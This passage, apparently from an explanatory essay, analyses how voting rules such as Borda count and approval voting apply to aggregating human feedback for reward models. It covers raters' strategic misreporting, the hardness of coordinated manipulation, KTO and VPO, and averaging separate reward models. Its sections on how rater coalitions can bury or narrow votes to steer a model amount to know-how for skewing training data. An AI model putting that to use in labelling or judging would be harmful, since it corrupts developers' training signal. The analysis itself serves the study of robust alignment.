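Each rater uses D to fill a place in the ranking because it seems harmless, but their combined ballots make D win. With shares of pairwise wins as rewards, a uniform starting policy and β = 10, misreporting raises D's probability from almost zero to about 75%.

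A rater gains by burying here as long as at most one of the other two does it. If both do, the rater does better to answer honestly. For the rater who likes A best, an honest ballot then produces a tie between B and C. Raters therefore can't choose their best ballot without guessing what the others will do. The developer could not tell from the reported ballots that D was everyone's last choice.

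The same accident can happen among raters who share a ranking. Suppose five of nine raters rank three responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A. Honest ballots give B 11 points, A 10 and C 6. If two or three of the five bury B by ranking it last, A wins. If all five do, C wins with 11 points to A's 10 and B's 6, so the five get their last choice instead of their second.

Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, call this overshooting. They define a strategic vote as safe if it can't leave the voter worse off, however many like-minded voters also cast it. They prove that every non-dictatorial rule under which at least three options can win sometimes allows a safe strategic vote. Burying B is safe for the original three A-raters, because A at least ties with B whether one, two or all three do it, but it is unsafe for the group of five. The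 definition doesn't account for retaliation by raters with different preferences, such as the two who could respond by electing C.

### What a manipulator has to know

Teplova and Ianovski prove that, under Borda count and similar rules, a lone manipulator needs only the other voters' total scores, not their ballots, to construct a lie that works if any does. The manipulator first ranks the responses they prefer to the one that would win if they voted honestly, from highest score to lowest. They then rank the rest from lowest score to highest. For one of the three A-raters, only A is better than B, the honest winner, and C has fewer points than B, so this method produces the ranking A, C, B.

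Without some idea of the scores, lying is a poor bet. A false label that C beats B takes a win from B and gives it to C. Write p₁ for the chance that this turns a win for B into a win for A, p₂ for the chance that it turns a win for A into a win for C, and p₃ for the chance that it turns a win for B into a win for C. With the same values as before, the lie pays if

p₁ × (1 − u) > p₂ + p₃ × u.

If the three chances are equal, the condition becomes 1 − u > 1 + u, which never holds. A rater who knows nothing about which response is ahead should therefore answer honestly. But if the rater has reason to think C is far behind, and p₁ is ten times as large as each of the other two chances, the rater gains on average by lying for any u below about 0.82.

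In practice, raters seem to need only rough information about the other votes to manipulate Borda count. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically against eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and the networks received one of six kinds of limited information about the other votes. Borda count was highly manipulable under these conditions. Instant runoff was resistant to the networks, although an ideal manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The elections were about the size of the small examples here, and much smaller than a commercial labelling project.

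Raters could get such information from the model's responses. Developers often collect comparisons in rounds, sampling responses from the latest version of the model each time. If B won the last round, responses like B will appear more often in the next, so an attentive rater can see which kind of response is ahead. Raters who talk to one another could also learn how many of them share a favourite.

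The value of a lie also depends on the optimisation strength and the starting policy, which raters normally don't know, and on how the reward model generalises. A label meant to lower B's reward might also lower A's if the two have similar features. Theorems about elections don't cover this risk, which could make a lie backfire even when the rater has judged the votes correctly.

Conitzer and Walsh list unfairness among the harms of strategic voting, because well-informed voters end up with more effective votes than everyone else. They also mention that voters waste effort working out how to vote, and that a widely liked option may lose because everyone expects it to.

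### Raters who see only assigned pairs

Most raters compare pairs chosen by a developer instead of ranking a full list, which removes some opportunities to lie. An A-rater who receives A and B, or A and C, helps A most by telling the truth. The rater can bury B only when comparing it with C, and a rater who sees just those two responses may not know that A exists.

A rater can follow a general policy of misreporting to help an answer they haven't seen. For example, someone who wants the model to take their side in a political dispute could mark balanced answers as worse than incoherent ones whenever the two appear together, in order to help the partisan answer. If the reward model treats balanced answers alike, the false labels lower the scores of all of them.

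Giving each rater fewer pairs does not by itself reduce what an organised group can do. With random assignment, buriers who make up 40% of the raters will supply about 40% of the labels on B against C, whether each labels one pair or a thousand. The share formula still applies, with s as the buriers' share of the labels. However, no single person has much influence, so the group needs more members or accounts.

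Raters who can give incomplete feedback can also misreport in other ways. Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, distinguish flipping a preference, omitting a real one, and adding a false one. They study groups of voters with identical preferences, which include one person with several accounts. Such voters can gain from all three kinds of misreporting under a rule that counts how often each option is preferred, which is equivalent to Borda count when ballots are complete.

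Raters can also change the winner by skipping comparisons, without stating anything false. If two of the three A-raters skip the comparison between B and C, B loses 2 points and C gains none, so A wins by 6 points to 5. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward is less sensitive to this, because the remaining B–C labels still all favour B. B stays ahead of A, though its lead shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.16 if two A-raters skip the pair and to about 0.05 if all three do. If the developer passes each skipped pair to another rater, skipping has no effect in this example, since everyone prefers B to C.

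Kruger and Terzopoulou look for a rule that resists these tactics among those that assign points by an option's position in each voter's preferences. Some resist both flipping and adding, and others resist only omission. Only the trivial rule that always declares all options tied resists omission as well as flipping or adding.

Asking raters to rank only their top few responses does not reliably prevent misreporting either. Teplova and Ianovski compared versions of Borda count that give points only to the first k places. For any two of these versions, apart from a special case with two voters, voters can manipulate each one on some sets of ballots where they cannot manipulate the other.

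### Computational hardness

Finding a useful lie under Borda count takes too little computation to deter a single manipulator. Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple procedure from 1989 that puts the manipulator's favourite response first, then fills each remaining place with any response that can go there without beating the favourite. If this fails, no ballot would have made the favourite win.

Manipulation is harder for two raters than for one because they have to coordinate. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z. One honest rater ranks them Y, W, X, Z and another ranks them X, Y, W, Z, so the scores are W 3, X 4, Y 5 and Z 0. Two manipulators want Z to win, and Z wins ties. If both rank Z first, it gets 6 points. Each must then give 2, 1 and 0 points to the other three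 responses so that their combined points for W are at most 3, for X at most 2 and for Y at most 1.

If both raters submit the obvious ballot, Z, W, X, Y, then W gets 4 points from them and wins with 7. If one instead submits Z, X, W, Y and the other submits Z, W, Y, X, the strategy works, and all four responses finish with 6. Half the raters have then elected Z, which the other half put last.

Davies and colleagues prove that fitting the points into the gaps is NP-hard for two manipulators, even if they know all the scores. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of responses. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, deciding whether two orderings of the numbers 1 to n can be added place by place to give a specified list of totals. The two orderings correspond to the manipulators' ballots, and the totals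 to the largest number of points each rival can receive without winning.

This result offers much less protection than it seems to, because it concerns the worst case, and Davies and colleagues found that typical cases are easy. They generated random elections with 4 to 128 candidates and tested quick methods that don't always find the smallest successful group. The best method, which gives priority to the rival with the largest average gap left to fill, found the smallest successful group in 99% of 32,502 elections with independent random votes and in more than 99% of those with correlated votes.

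A group can avoid the puzzle by using an older method, for which one manipulator more than the minimum is always enough. Each manipulator in turn ranks the favourite first and the rest in reverse order of their current scores. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, this method needs three manipulators. NP-hardness therefore makes it difficult to tell whether a group is just big enough or one person short, but a group that can recruit another member hardly needs to know.

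Manipulation is also easy when there are as many manipulators as honest raters. In *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, Shen, Tang and Deng (2020) show this for two manipulators and two honest raters. Each manipulator reverses one honest ballot, then moves their shared favourite to the top. A ballot and its reverse give every response the same total, so the honest votes cancel out and the favourite at least ties for first place. This method produces the two successful ballots for Z. If one honest vote counts more than the others, the problem becomes NP-hard. Shen and colleagues conjecture that it is hard whenever the manipulators have less total weight than the honest raters.

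The number of responses also affects how hard it is to compute a manipulation. Conitzer and Walsh explain that if this number is fixed and every rater counts equally, a computer can check every combination of the manipulators' ballots in polynomial time. Two manipulators ranking four responses have only 300 different pairs of ballots to choose from. With nine responses they have about 66 billion, but the quick methods make an exhaustive search unnecessary.

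If votes have different weights, for example because a developer trusts some raters more, computing a manipulation is NP-hard for coalitions even with three responses. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) finds that when voters can rank only some of the options, this becomes easy under one way of scoring incomplete ballots but remains NP-hard under two others. If a coalition only wants to stop a particular response from winning, computing how to vote is easy even with weighted votes, according to Conitzer and Walsh's summary of the results.

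The coalition's task is even easier when raters label pairs separately and nobody checks that their labels form a consistent ranking. The problem with two manipulators is hard because each ballot must use every rank exactly once, and unchecked pairwise labels remove that restriction. The manipulators mark their favourite as the winner of all its comparisons, then divide the wins from the other pairs so that no rival gets enough to beat it. This is a standard network-flow problem, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of responses.

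## Would approval voting give a better or safer reward?

Under approval voting, raters can't bury a rival response, because the ballot has no ranking in which to push it below another. An approval also records whether a rater finds a response good enough, which a comparison can't. But the result depends on how strict each rater is, and raters can gain by withholding approval from responses they find good enough. There is little direct evidence on how this affects training, because hardly anyone has fitted a language model to approvals counted as votes.

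### From approvals to a reward

The developer shows raters a prompt and a response and asks whether the response is acceptable. Write q(x, y) for the share of raters who approve of response y. A reward model can estimate this share by giving each response a score s(x, y) and minimising

L(s) = −Σ [a × log σ(s(x, y)) + (1 − a) × log(1 − σ(s(x, y)))].

The sum runs over all marks, and a is 1 for an approval and 0 for a disapproval. If each score can take any value, the minimum is where σ(s(x, y)) = q(x, y). This condition involves only the response y, whereas in Bradley–Terry fitting each response's score depends on the responses it is compared with.

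The developer can use either the estimated share q or its log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), as the reward. Both rank the responses in the same order, but they affect training differently. With the share as reward, the policy's average reward is the chance that a random rater approves of a random response from it. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. A rise in approval from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 to the share and 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 and 2.40. Training on log-odds therefore rewards the model much more for winning over the last few objectors. A response that everyone approves of has infinite log-odds, so the log-odds reward also needs a penalty on large scores.

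### Thumbs-up data and KTO

Thumbs-up buttons collect approval votes, but each user normally judges one response to their own prompt, so users rarely vote on the same responses. Many users press nothing, which doesn't show whether they approved. The reward model can estimate the share of users who would approve of a response only by pooling votes on similar responses.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a way to train a policy directly on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. They argue that such labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let R be log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) minus a reference point, which KTO estimates from the policy's overall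 distance from the starting policy. The loss is

λ_D × (1 − σ(bR)) for a desirable response, and λ_U × σ(bR) for an undesirable one.

Here b is a positive constant, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on the two kinds of label. If a share q of raters label y desirable, the average loss on y is

q × λ_D + [(1 − q) × λ_U − q × λ_D] × σ(bR).

The sign of the bracket determines the direction of training. KTO makes y more likely, relative to the reference point, when q exceeds λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D), and less likely when q is below it. With equal weights, this threshold is one half, so KTO pushes up any response that a majority of raters approve. It pushes up a response with 90% approval four times as strongly as one with 60%, whereas the logistic fit above would settle on a different score for each.

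Ethayarajh and colleagues give a related result for two responses with contradictory labels. DPO's optimal policy can still make the minority's preferred response the more likely one if it was likely enough under the starting policy. With a 60–40 split and an optimisation strength of 10, it would have to start out about 58 times as likely as the majority's. A KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of the majority's response relative to the other.

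Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the labels so that the desirable ones have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. At a ratio of 1, the bar equals the overall share of desirable labels in the data, so whether a response clears it depends partly on how its rivals were labeled. Three of the five raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If each rater approves of their top two, 10 of the 15 labels are approvals, and the recommended range puts the bar between 57% and 67%. A has 60% approval, so training could make it more or less likely, depending on the ratio chosen.

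In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did at least as well as DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable labels.

These results are weak evidence about approval voting, because nearly all the labels came from comparisons. The researchers marked the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. If all pairs come up equally often, a response's share of desirable labels is its Borda score. In a further test, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, but each label still recorded whether that response had beaten another. The experiments show that a model can learn well from unpaired labels, but not whether judgements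 of acceptability make a better reward.

KTO has had several successors. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual. *MR-Align* sorts its examples into a chosen set and a rejected set, with no category for responses that raters disagree about. *SLIME* (2026) still presents KTO as a method that can handle far fewer desirable examples than undesirable ones. This work treats the labels as training signals and pays little attention to who gave them.

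### Approvals counted as votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, came closer to counting votes. They used the votes that Reddit users had given to comments. If two comments have v₁ and v₂ votes, their method trains the first to beat the second with probability

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where c is a positive constant that reduces the influence of small counts. Standard training would record 15 votes against 14 as a plain win. With c = 1, the target is 0.52, compared with 0.91 for 101 votes against 9. The method works on pairs, but a reward of log(v + c) meets every target exactly, so with free scores it ranks responses by their vote totals, as approval voting does.

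A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat the outputs of its starting model 51.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for DPO. A version of DPO that softened every label by the same amount, ignoring the votes, reached 48.4%. Most of the gain may therefore have come from softer labels. With a smaller model, the lead over DPO was only half a percentage point. Reddit votes also depend on how many people saw a comment, which a proper ballot would control for.

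Very little work from 2025 and 2026 explicitly treats raters' approvals of AI responses as votes. Most of the field, including An and Du, describes alignment as pooling pairwise judgements. In the nearest exception, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which responses a society should consent to. Their methods return a set of acceptable responses, but they train no model and assume that raters are truthful.

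Part of Dong and colleagues' data comes from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of contested prompts, and could also flag responses as unacceptable. On 175 of the 319 prompts that Dong and colleagues analysed, at least one response had everyone's approval. But flagging was optional and unflagged responses counted as approved, which probably made participants look more tolerant than a direct question would have.

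On 50 of the 319 prompts, accepting every response with majority approval meant accepting at least one that a minority could have blocked under a standard that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. Under this standard, a group with a share g of the raters can block a response if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than a share 1 − g of the responses to it. In the running example, the two raters who put A last make up 40% of the raters and prefer two-thirds of the responses to A. That is more than 60%, so they could block A even if the other three approve of it.

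### Where the raters draw the line

Rankings alone don't determine an approval result.

| Who approves of what | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone approves of their top response | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Everyone approves of their top two | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| The A-raters approve of one, the others of two | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| The A-raters approve of two, the others of one | 3 | 5 | 0 | B |

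A always gets three approvals, so the result depends on whether the three raters who like A best also find B acceptable. B wins if at least two of them do, and ties with A if one does.

This dependence can be an advantage, because the line adds information that a ranking lacks. In the earlier example with utilities from 0 to 1, Borda count chose B whether the three A-raters valued B at 0.9 or at 0.1. If every rater approves of responses worth more than 0.5 to them, B wins in the first case and A in the second, and each winner has the higher average utility. The result can also change in the Pell Grant example, because high-income customers might well find an answer that mentions the grant acceptable even though they prefer one without it. If they do, and low-income students reject answers without it, mentioning the grant gets 100% approval and omitting it gets 80%.

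An approval vote doesn't distinguish an excellent response from a barely tolerable one, so a response that 90% of raters love and 10% reject loses to one that every rater finds just good enough to approve. Approval votes also become less informative as models improve, because more responses meet every rater's threshold and tie for the top score. As long as no rater approves a response while rejecting one they prefer, approval voting never ranks a response above one that every rater prefers, but the two can tie.

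### A random line gives Borda count

Suppose a rater ranks m responses and approves of the top K, where K is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to m − 1. The response in place j gets an approval whenever K is at least j, which has probability

(m − j) / (m − 1).

The numerator is the response's Borda points on that ballot. A response's expected number of approvals across all raters is therefore its total Borda points divided by m − 1. For the five raters, A, B and C have 6, 7 and 2 Borda points, and their expected approvals are half that, at 3, 3.5 and 1.

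Chance still affects the result on any one set of ballots. B wins half the time, ties with A three times in eight and loses once in eight. With many raters, the totals settle into Borda order, provided the raters' cut-offs are unrelated to their rankings. If the A-raters are the strict ones, A can win however many raters there are.

Other distributions of K produce other rules. If each rater approves of two responses with probability p and otherwise of one, B receives an average of 2 + 3p approvals and overtakes A once p exceeds one-third. Approval voting becomes Borda count, on average, when raters place their approval lines in the ranking without regard to how good the responses are.

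The result changes if the random cutoff is a utility level instead. If each rater approves of every response above a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a response with utility u to a rater gets that rater's approval with probability u. Its expected number of approvals therefore equals its total utility across raters, which can't be worked out from any number of error-free comparisons. A developer could try to use this by asking each rater whether a response deserves at least a randomly chosen mark out of ten, but this would work only to the extent that raters mean the same thing by the marks.

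### Honest raters with different standards

Raters differ on which responses are unacceptable, even when they rank them the same way. One CoVal prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Four of its 14 raters gave identical personal rankings of the four responses, but one flagged nothing as unacceptable, two flagged the last response, and one flagged the last two. Another rater flagged all four responses.

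If every rater judges every response, someone who approves of everything adds one to each total and doesn't affect the ranking. But if raters see different responses, a mediocre response judged by lenient raters can outscore a good one judged by strict raters. Assigning responses at random removes this bias on average, though with only a few ratings per response, the totals are still very noisy.

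Developers could try to set the approval threshold themselves by collecting scores from 1 to 5 and counting 4 and above as approval. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) finds that many major open-source projects similarly collect graded judgements, reduce them to two or three levels and then in effect average them. But a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4, so the same opinion could still count as approval from one rater and not from the other.

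A statistical correction gives each rater i a leniency term, bᵢ:

P(rater i approves of y) = σ(s(y) + bᵢ).

Community Notes, which attaches user-written context to social media posts, goes further by also accounting for raters' viewpoints. According to Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, its model of ratings has one term for the rater's general positivity, one for the note's quality and one for how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. The system publishes a note if its quality term is high enough, so a note needs support from more than one side.

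The leniency correction has a cost that is easy to miss. Take a rater who approves of exactly one of two responses, y and z. Under the model above, the chance that it is y is

σ(s(y) + bᵢ − s(z) − bᵢ) = σ(s(y) − s(z)).

The rater's leniency cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. Removing standards completely therefore turns approvals back into comparisons, which don't show whether either response was good enough. The correction also assumes that low approval rates come from strictness. If low-income students reject most of an assistant's answers because most of the answers fail them, the model will treat their rejections as strictness.

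### Judging a response without its rivals

If raters apply fixed standards, a response's approval share doesn't depend on what else is in the pool, so adding C or near-copies of it no longer helps B as it did under Borda count. Dong and colleagues prove a converse for rules that decide which responses to accept. If a rule judges each response independently of the others, treats raters alike, treats equally valued responses alike and never counts an extra approval against a response, it must accept responses based on a fixed threshold for approval share.

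Real raters' standards may well shift depending on which other responses they see. If the raters see only A and B, each might approve of just their favourite, and A wins by 3 to 2. Seeing C as well could make B look respectable to the A-raters, and B would then win by 5 to 3. The result would depend on the pool of responses, as it does with Borda count, but here because the raters' judgments change. Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly suggest that people's reference point gives too much weight to the outputs they have recently judged. Showing responses one at a time, against a written standard, should reduce the effect but probably can't remove it, because raters remember what they have just seen.

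### Two grades of response

Approval voting's reputation for honesty rests on a result that Brams and Fishburn proved in *Approval Voting* (1978). If a voter sees candidates as either good or bad and is indifferent within each group, then approving all the good ones and none of the bad ones is at least as good as any other ballot, whatever the other voters do. An extra approval can change the outcome only by helping the approved response win, so such a rater has no reason to withhold approval from a good response or give it to a bad one. The rater therefore needs no strategy and gains nothing from knowing how others vote.

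Among systems in which voters mark candidates without ranking them, approval voting is the only one with this guarantee however voters divide the candidates into two grades. The guarantee doesn't conflict with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that must work for any ranking. According to *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2014), later strategic analyses by Marc Vorsatz assume two grades throughout.

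When raters use only two grades, the voting rules also agree. In a head-to-head vote, y's lead over z equals y's approvals minus z's, so the approval winner never loses to another response by majority. Honest Borda scores, with ties counted as half, rank the responses in the same order. But under Borda count, a rater who likes two responses equally can still gain by pretending to prefer the one with the better chance of winning.

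Some training data fit this two-grade pattern reasonably well. A program passes its tests or doesn't, and a rater checking for dangerous instructions may care only whether a response contains them. For style, tone or political balance, most raters will see more than two grades.

### Strategic narrowing

The guarantee fails with three grades. A rater who ranks the responses A, B, C should always approve of A and never of C, but whether to approve of B depends on which responses are in contention. Approving of B could make A lose if the contest is between A and B, while withholding approval could let C win if it is between B and C. Brams and Fishburn call a voting system strategyproof for a voter only if one ballot is never worse than the alternatives, but here approving of A alone and approving of both A and B are each best in some situation.

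Raters narrow their approvals when they approve of fewer responses than they find acceptable. Suppose all five raters start by approving of their top two, so B leads A by 5 to 3. If two of the A-raters withdraw their approval of B, A and B tie at 3. If all three do, A wins by 3 to 2. C stays at 2 throughout, whereas under Borda count it came within a point of winning when all three A-raters buried B.

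A rater can narrow their ballot without reversing their true order of preference. Endriss (2007), in *Manipulation in Approval Voting*, calls a ballot sincere if the voter ranks every approved candidate above every disapproved one. For someone who ranks A, B, C, the ballots {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C} are all sincere. A rater who narrows votes like someone with higher standards, and no one can tell the two apart from their ballots alone.

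Brams and Fishburn prove that when a rater sorts responses into three levels of preference, every sensible approval ballot is sincere, but with four or more levels a sensible ballot can be insincere. Suppose a rater ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Some of the other raters like W and X equally, the rest like Y and Z equally, and the rater doesn't know which camp is larger. Approving W and Y breaks the tie in the rater's favor either way, but the ballot is insincere because it skips X, which the rater prefers to Y. The reason to skip X depends on the rater's uncertainty. *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* (Endriss, 2012) shows that a voter who knows all the other ballots always has a sincere best reply, under some assumptions about how voters compare ties.

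A similar result holds for a trained policy. Suppose that approval shares serve as rewards, each response's score can change independently of the others, and the rater knows how the other raters voted. If the rater withdraws approval from response B, only B's reward falls, so B becomes less likely and the other responses gain probability in proportion to what they already had. This benefits the rater exactly when they value B less than the average of the model's other responses. Their best ballot therefore approves every response they value above the resulting model's average output. Such a ballot always respects their true ranking, since it approves everything above a cutoff and nothing below it, and the cutoff rises as the model improves.

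The A-raters value A at 1, B at u and C at 0. If the raters honestly approve of their top two and the starting policy is uniform, narrowing benefits the A-raters when u is below σ(0.2 × β). The next table compares this with two raters burying B when the rewards are shares of pairwise wins.

| Optimisation strength β | Narrowing pays if u is below | Burying pays if u is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
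| 5 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

More raters have a reason to narrow than to bury, especially under weak optimisation. The threshold for narrowing also stays the same however many A-raters do it, whereas burying becomes less attractive as more raters do it. So in this example, approval voting makes strategic behaviour more common but less destructive.

Widespread narrowing can still do serious harm, because it reduces approval voting to a count of first choices. Brams and Fishburn discuss New York's 1970 Senate election, in which each voter had one vote. The conservative James Buckley won with 39%, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split the rest with 37% and 24%. A majority almost certainly preferred either of them to Buckley. An estimate they cite suggests that under approval voting Goodell would have won with about 59%, ahead of Buckley and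 Ottinger at about 55% each. But if Ottinger's and Goodell's supporters had withheld approval from each other's candidate, Buckley would have won again.

### Is approval harder to manipulate than Borda count?

Despite its title, Teplova and Ianovski's *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* compares the versions of Borda count described earlier only with one another, and versions of approval voting only with one another. Its approval rules also require every voter to approve of exactly k candidates.

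Under their test, one rule is more manipulable than another if every set of ballots that lets some voter gain by misreporting under the second rule also lets some voter gain by misreporting under the first. No two values of k are comparable by this test, whatever the number of voters and candidates. Two small cases with three responses show why, with ties going to A first.

If every rater ranks the responses B, A, C and chooses only one, B wins, which is everyone's first choice. If each chooses two, A and B tie and A wins the tie-break, but one rater can elect B by choosing B and C instead. In a second example, two raters rank B, A, C, one ranks A, B, C and one ranks C, A, B. If each chooses one, B wins, but the last rater prefers A to B and can switch to A, creating a tie that A wins. If each chooses two, A wins with all four votes, and no rater can get a better result by changing their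 vote alone.

The proofs include no simulations or estimates of how often manipulation works. Teplova and Ianovski conclude that the test is poorly suited to voting. They also consider a single voter who knows every ballot and cares only about the winner. This is very different from a labelling project with thousands of raters and a policy that responds to every score.

In the first of the two cases, the rater had to approve of C, their last choice, because the ballot required two approvals. Had the ballot allowed any number of approvals, they could have sincerely approved of B alone. A developer who asks raters to "pick the best two" therefore forces anyone who wants to approve of only one option to approve falsely of another.

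### Approvals and shared parameters

The guarantees for approval voting assume that a mark affects only the response it is about, and a real reward model breaks this assumption. One guarantee partly survives. Suppose training has reached the kind of strict minimum described earlier for comparisons, and a developer adds one approval of y with a tiny weight ε. The score of y then changes by approximately

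ε × (1 − σ(s(y))) × gᵀH⁻¹g,

where g now describes how y's score alone changes with each parameter, and H is defined as before. The same vector appears on both sides, so the change can't be negative. A comparison offers no such protection, since a vote for y over z can lower the rewards of both. An approval can still raise other responses by more than it raises y.

That is enough to undo strategyproofness, even with two grades. The earlier reward model subtracts 1 for each needless caveat and 1.1 for each factual slip. Suppose a rater accepts a response with one caveat or one slip, but rejects a response with two caveats. If they honestly approve the one-caveat response, the model's penalty might fall to 0.8 per caveat. With an optimisation strength of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the probability of the approved response then rises from 44% to 46%, but that of the two-caveat response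 rises from 16% to 21%. The rater would have done better to withhold their sincere approval, although working that out would take some knowledge of the model's features.

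## Is it better to pool votes or to average separate reward models?

Fitting a separate reward model to each rater or group keeps a record of who wants what, which pooling discards. Averaging those models improves on pooling only if a unit of reward means roughly the same for every rater, and comparisons alone can't establish that. If that is doubtful, combining the models' rankings of the responses by vote is safer, because rankings don't depend on the scale of each model's rewards. Separate models require labels that identify the rater, so a developer with anonymous labels generally has to pool them.

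### Four designs on the same labels

A developer can fit one reward model to everyone's labels. They can instead fit several models and then average their rewards, take a vote among them, or train for whichever group has the lowest reward.

| Design | What it assumes | Data it needs | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the labels | Raters share one reward, or a Borda-style compromise is acceptable | Comparisons, with or without names | Whoever supplies the most labels |
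| Average the models | A unit of reward means the same for every rater | Enough comparisons from each known rater or group | Raters with large gaps between their rewards |
| Let the models vote | Every rater's ranking deserves equal weight | The same as for averaging | Majorities or broad compromises, depending on the voting rule |
| Maximise the lowest reward | Reward levels are comparable between groups | Enough comparisons from every group, however small | The group with the lowest fitted reward |

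The example of the five raters shows how the designs differ. Three rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. With the same small penalty on large rewards as in the earlier majority-label example, each rater's own reward model gives 1.76 to their first choice, 0 to their second and −1.76 to their last.

| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| Average of separate rewards | 0.35 | 0.70 | −1.06 |
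| Models vote, Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Models vote, majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest lowest reward, probability in the policy | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Averaging gives the Borda order here because perfectly consistent labels lead each model to space its three responses evenly. The separate models add no information about strength of preference to the rankings. The last row ignores the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Always answering with B would give the A-raters an average reward of 0 and the other two raters 1.76, while answering with A a third of the time and B otherwise would give both groups 0.59.

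Pooling also gives more weight to people who label more pairs. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a version of this for choices between two responses, when everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. On average, a model trained on pooled labels affects each person's welfare exactly as if it answered every prompt by picking a random labeller and following their choice. Someone who labels twice as many pairs as another person is twice as likely to be picked.

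Few raters label enough pairs to support a model of their own, so developers usually have to fit models to groups. Each group's model still pools its members' preferences into a Borda-style compromise.

### The scale problem

A Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly a rater prefers one response from how consistently the rater chooses it. If a rater chooses X over Y a share p of the time, the fitted gap between the two rewards is log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who chooses X 99% of the time gets a gap of 4.6 in favor of X, and one who chooses Y 60% of the time gets a gap of 0.41 in favor of Y. When a developer averages the raters' models, the first rater outweighs eleven raters like the second.

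Suppose there are twelve raters, one of the consistent kind and eleven of the other. The total lead for X is 4.60 and the total lead for Y is 4.46, so averaging picks X. Pooling picks Y, which wins 55% of the labels. A vote among the models also picks Y, by 11 to 1.

Averaging would be right if the eleven were almost indifferent and the twelfth cared a great deal. But a rater may choose Y only 60% of the time because they are tired, read quickly or find the responses hard to understand. Random errors also limit the gap, so someone with an overwhelming preference who picks the wrong response 10% of the time can't get a gap above 2.2. An AI judge that always gives the same answer would get a huge gap, limited only by the penalty, so averaging it with human raters could let it outweigh them.

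One remedy is to rescale each rater's rewards so that their least favourite response gets 0 and their favourite gets 1:

normalised reward = (reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward).

Normalising each rater's rewards stops any rater from outweighing another just by having larger numbers, but it also gives a rater who barely cares as much weight as one who cares intensely. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility because the 20% of students with low incomes gain far more than the others lose. After normalisation, the gap between the two answers is 1 for every student, so leaving the grant out wins by 0.8 to 0.2. With only two responses, averaging normalised rewards is the same as majority vote.

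The pool of responses affects normalised rewards too. If a rater values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, the top two are 0.5 apart. Adding a response that the rater values at −9 shrinks the normalised gap between those two to 0.05, so the rater loses most of their influence over the choice between them. Normalising once over all prompts, instead of separately for each, at least preserves the difference between prompts that a rater cares about and prompts that they don't.

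How much the choice of design matters depends on what people disagree about. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to real choices in four areas. On trolley problems and chatbot responses, people wanted different things. On kidney allocation and food donations, they mostly wanted the same things with different intensity. When people differ only in intensity, most ways of combining their preferences will favor the same options.

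### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Wojtowicz and colleagues use his theorem to justify looking only at weighted sums. It makes two assumptions about how a society ranks lotteries, which here include policies that choose responses at random. The society's ranking must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. Social welfare then has to take the form

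W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

where uᵢ is person i's utility.

Under the expected-utility axioms, W and every uᵢ are linear in the lottery's probabilities. By the indifference condition, any change in the probabilities that leaves every uᵢ unchanged also leaves W unchanged. It follows from linear algebra that W must be a weighted sum of the uᵢ. A stronger condition, that society prefers whatever everyone prefers, ensures that at least one weight is positive.

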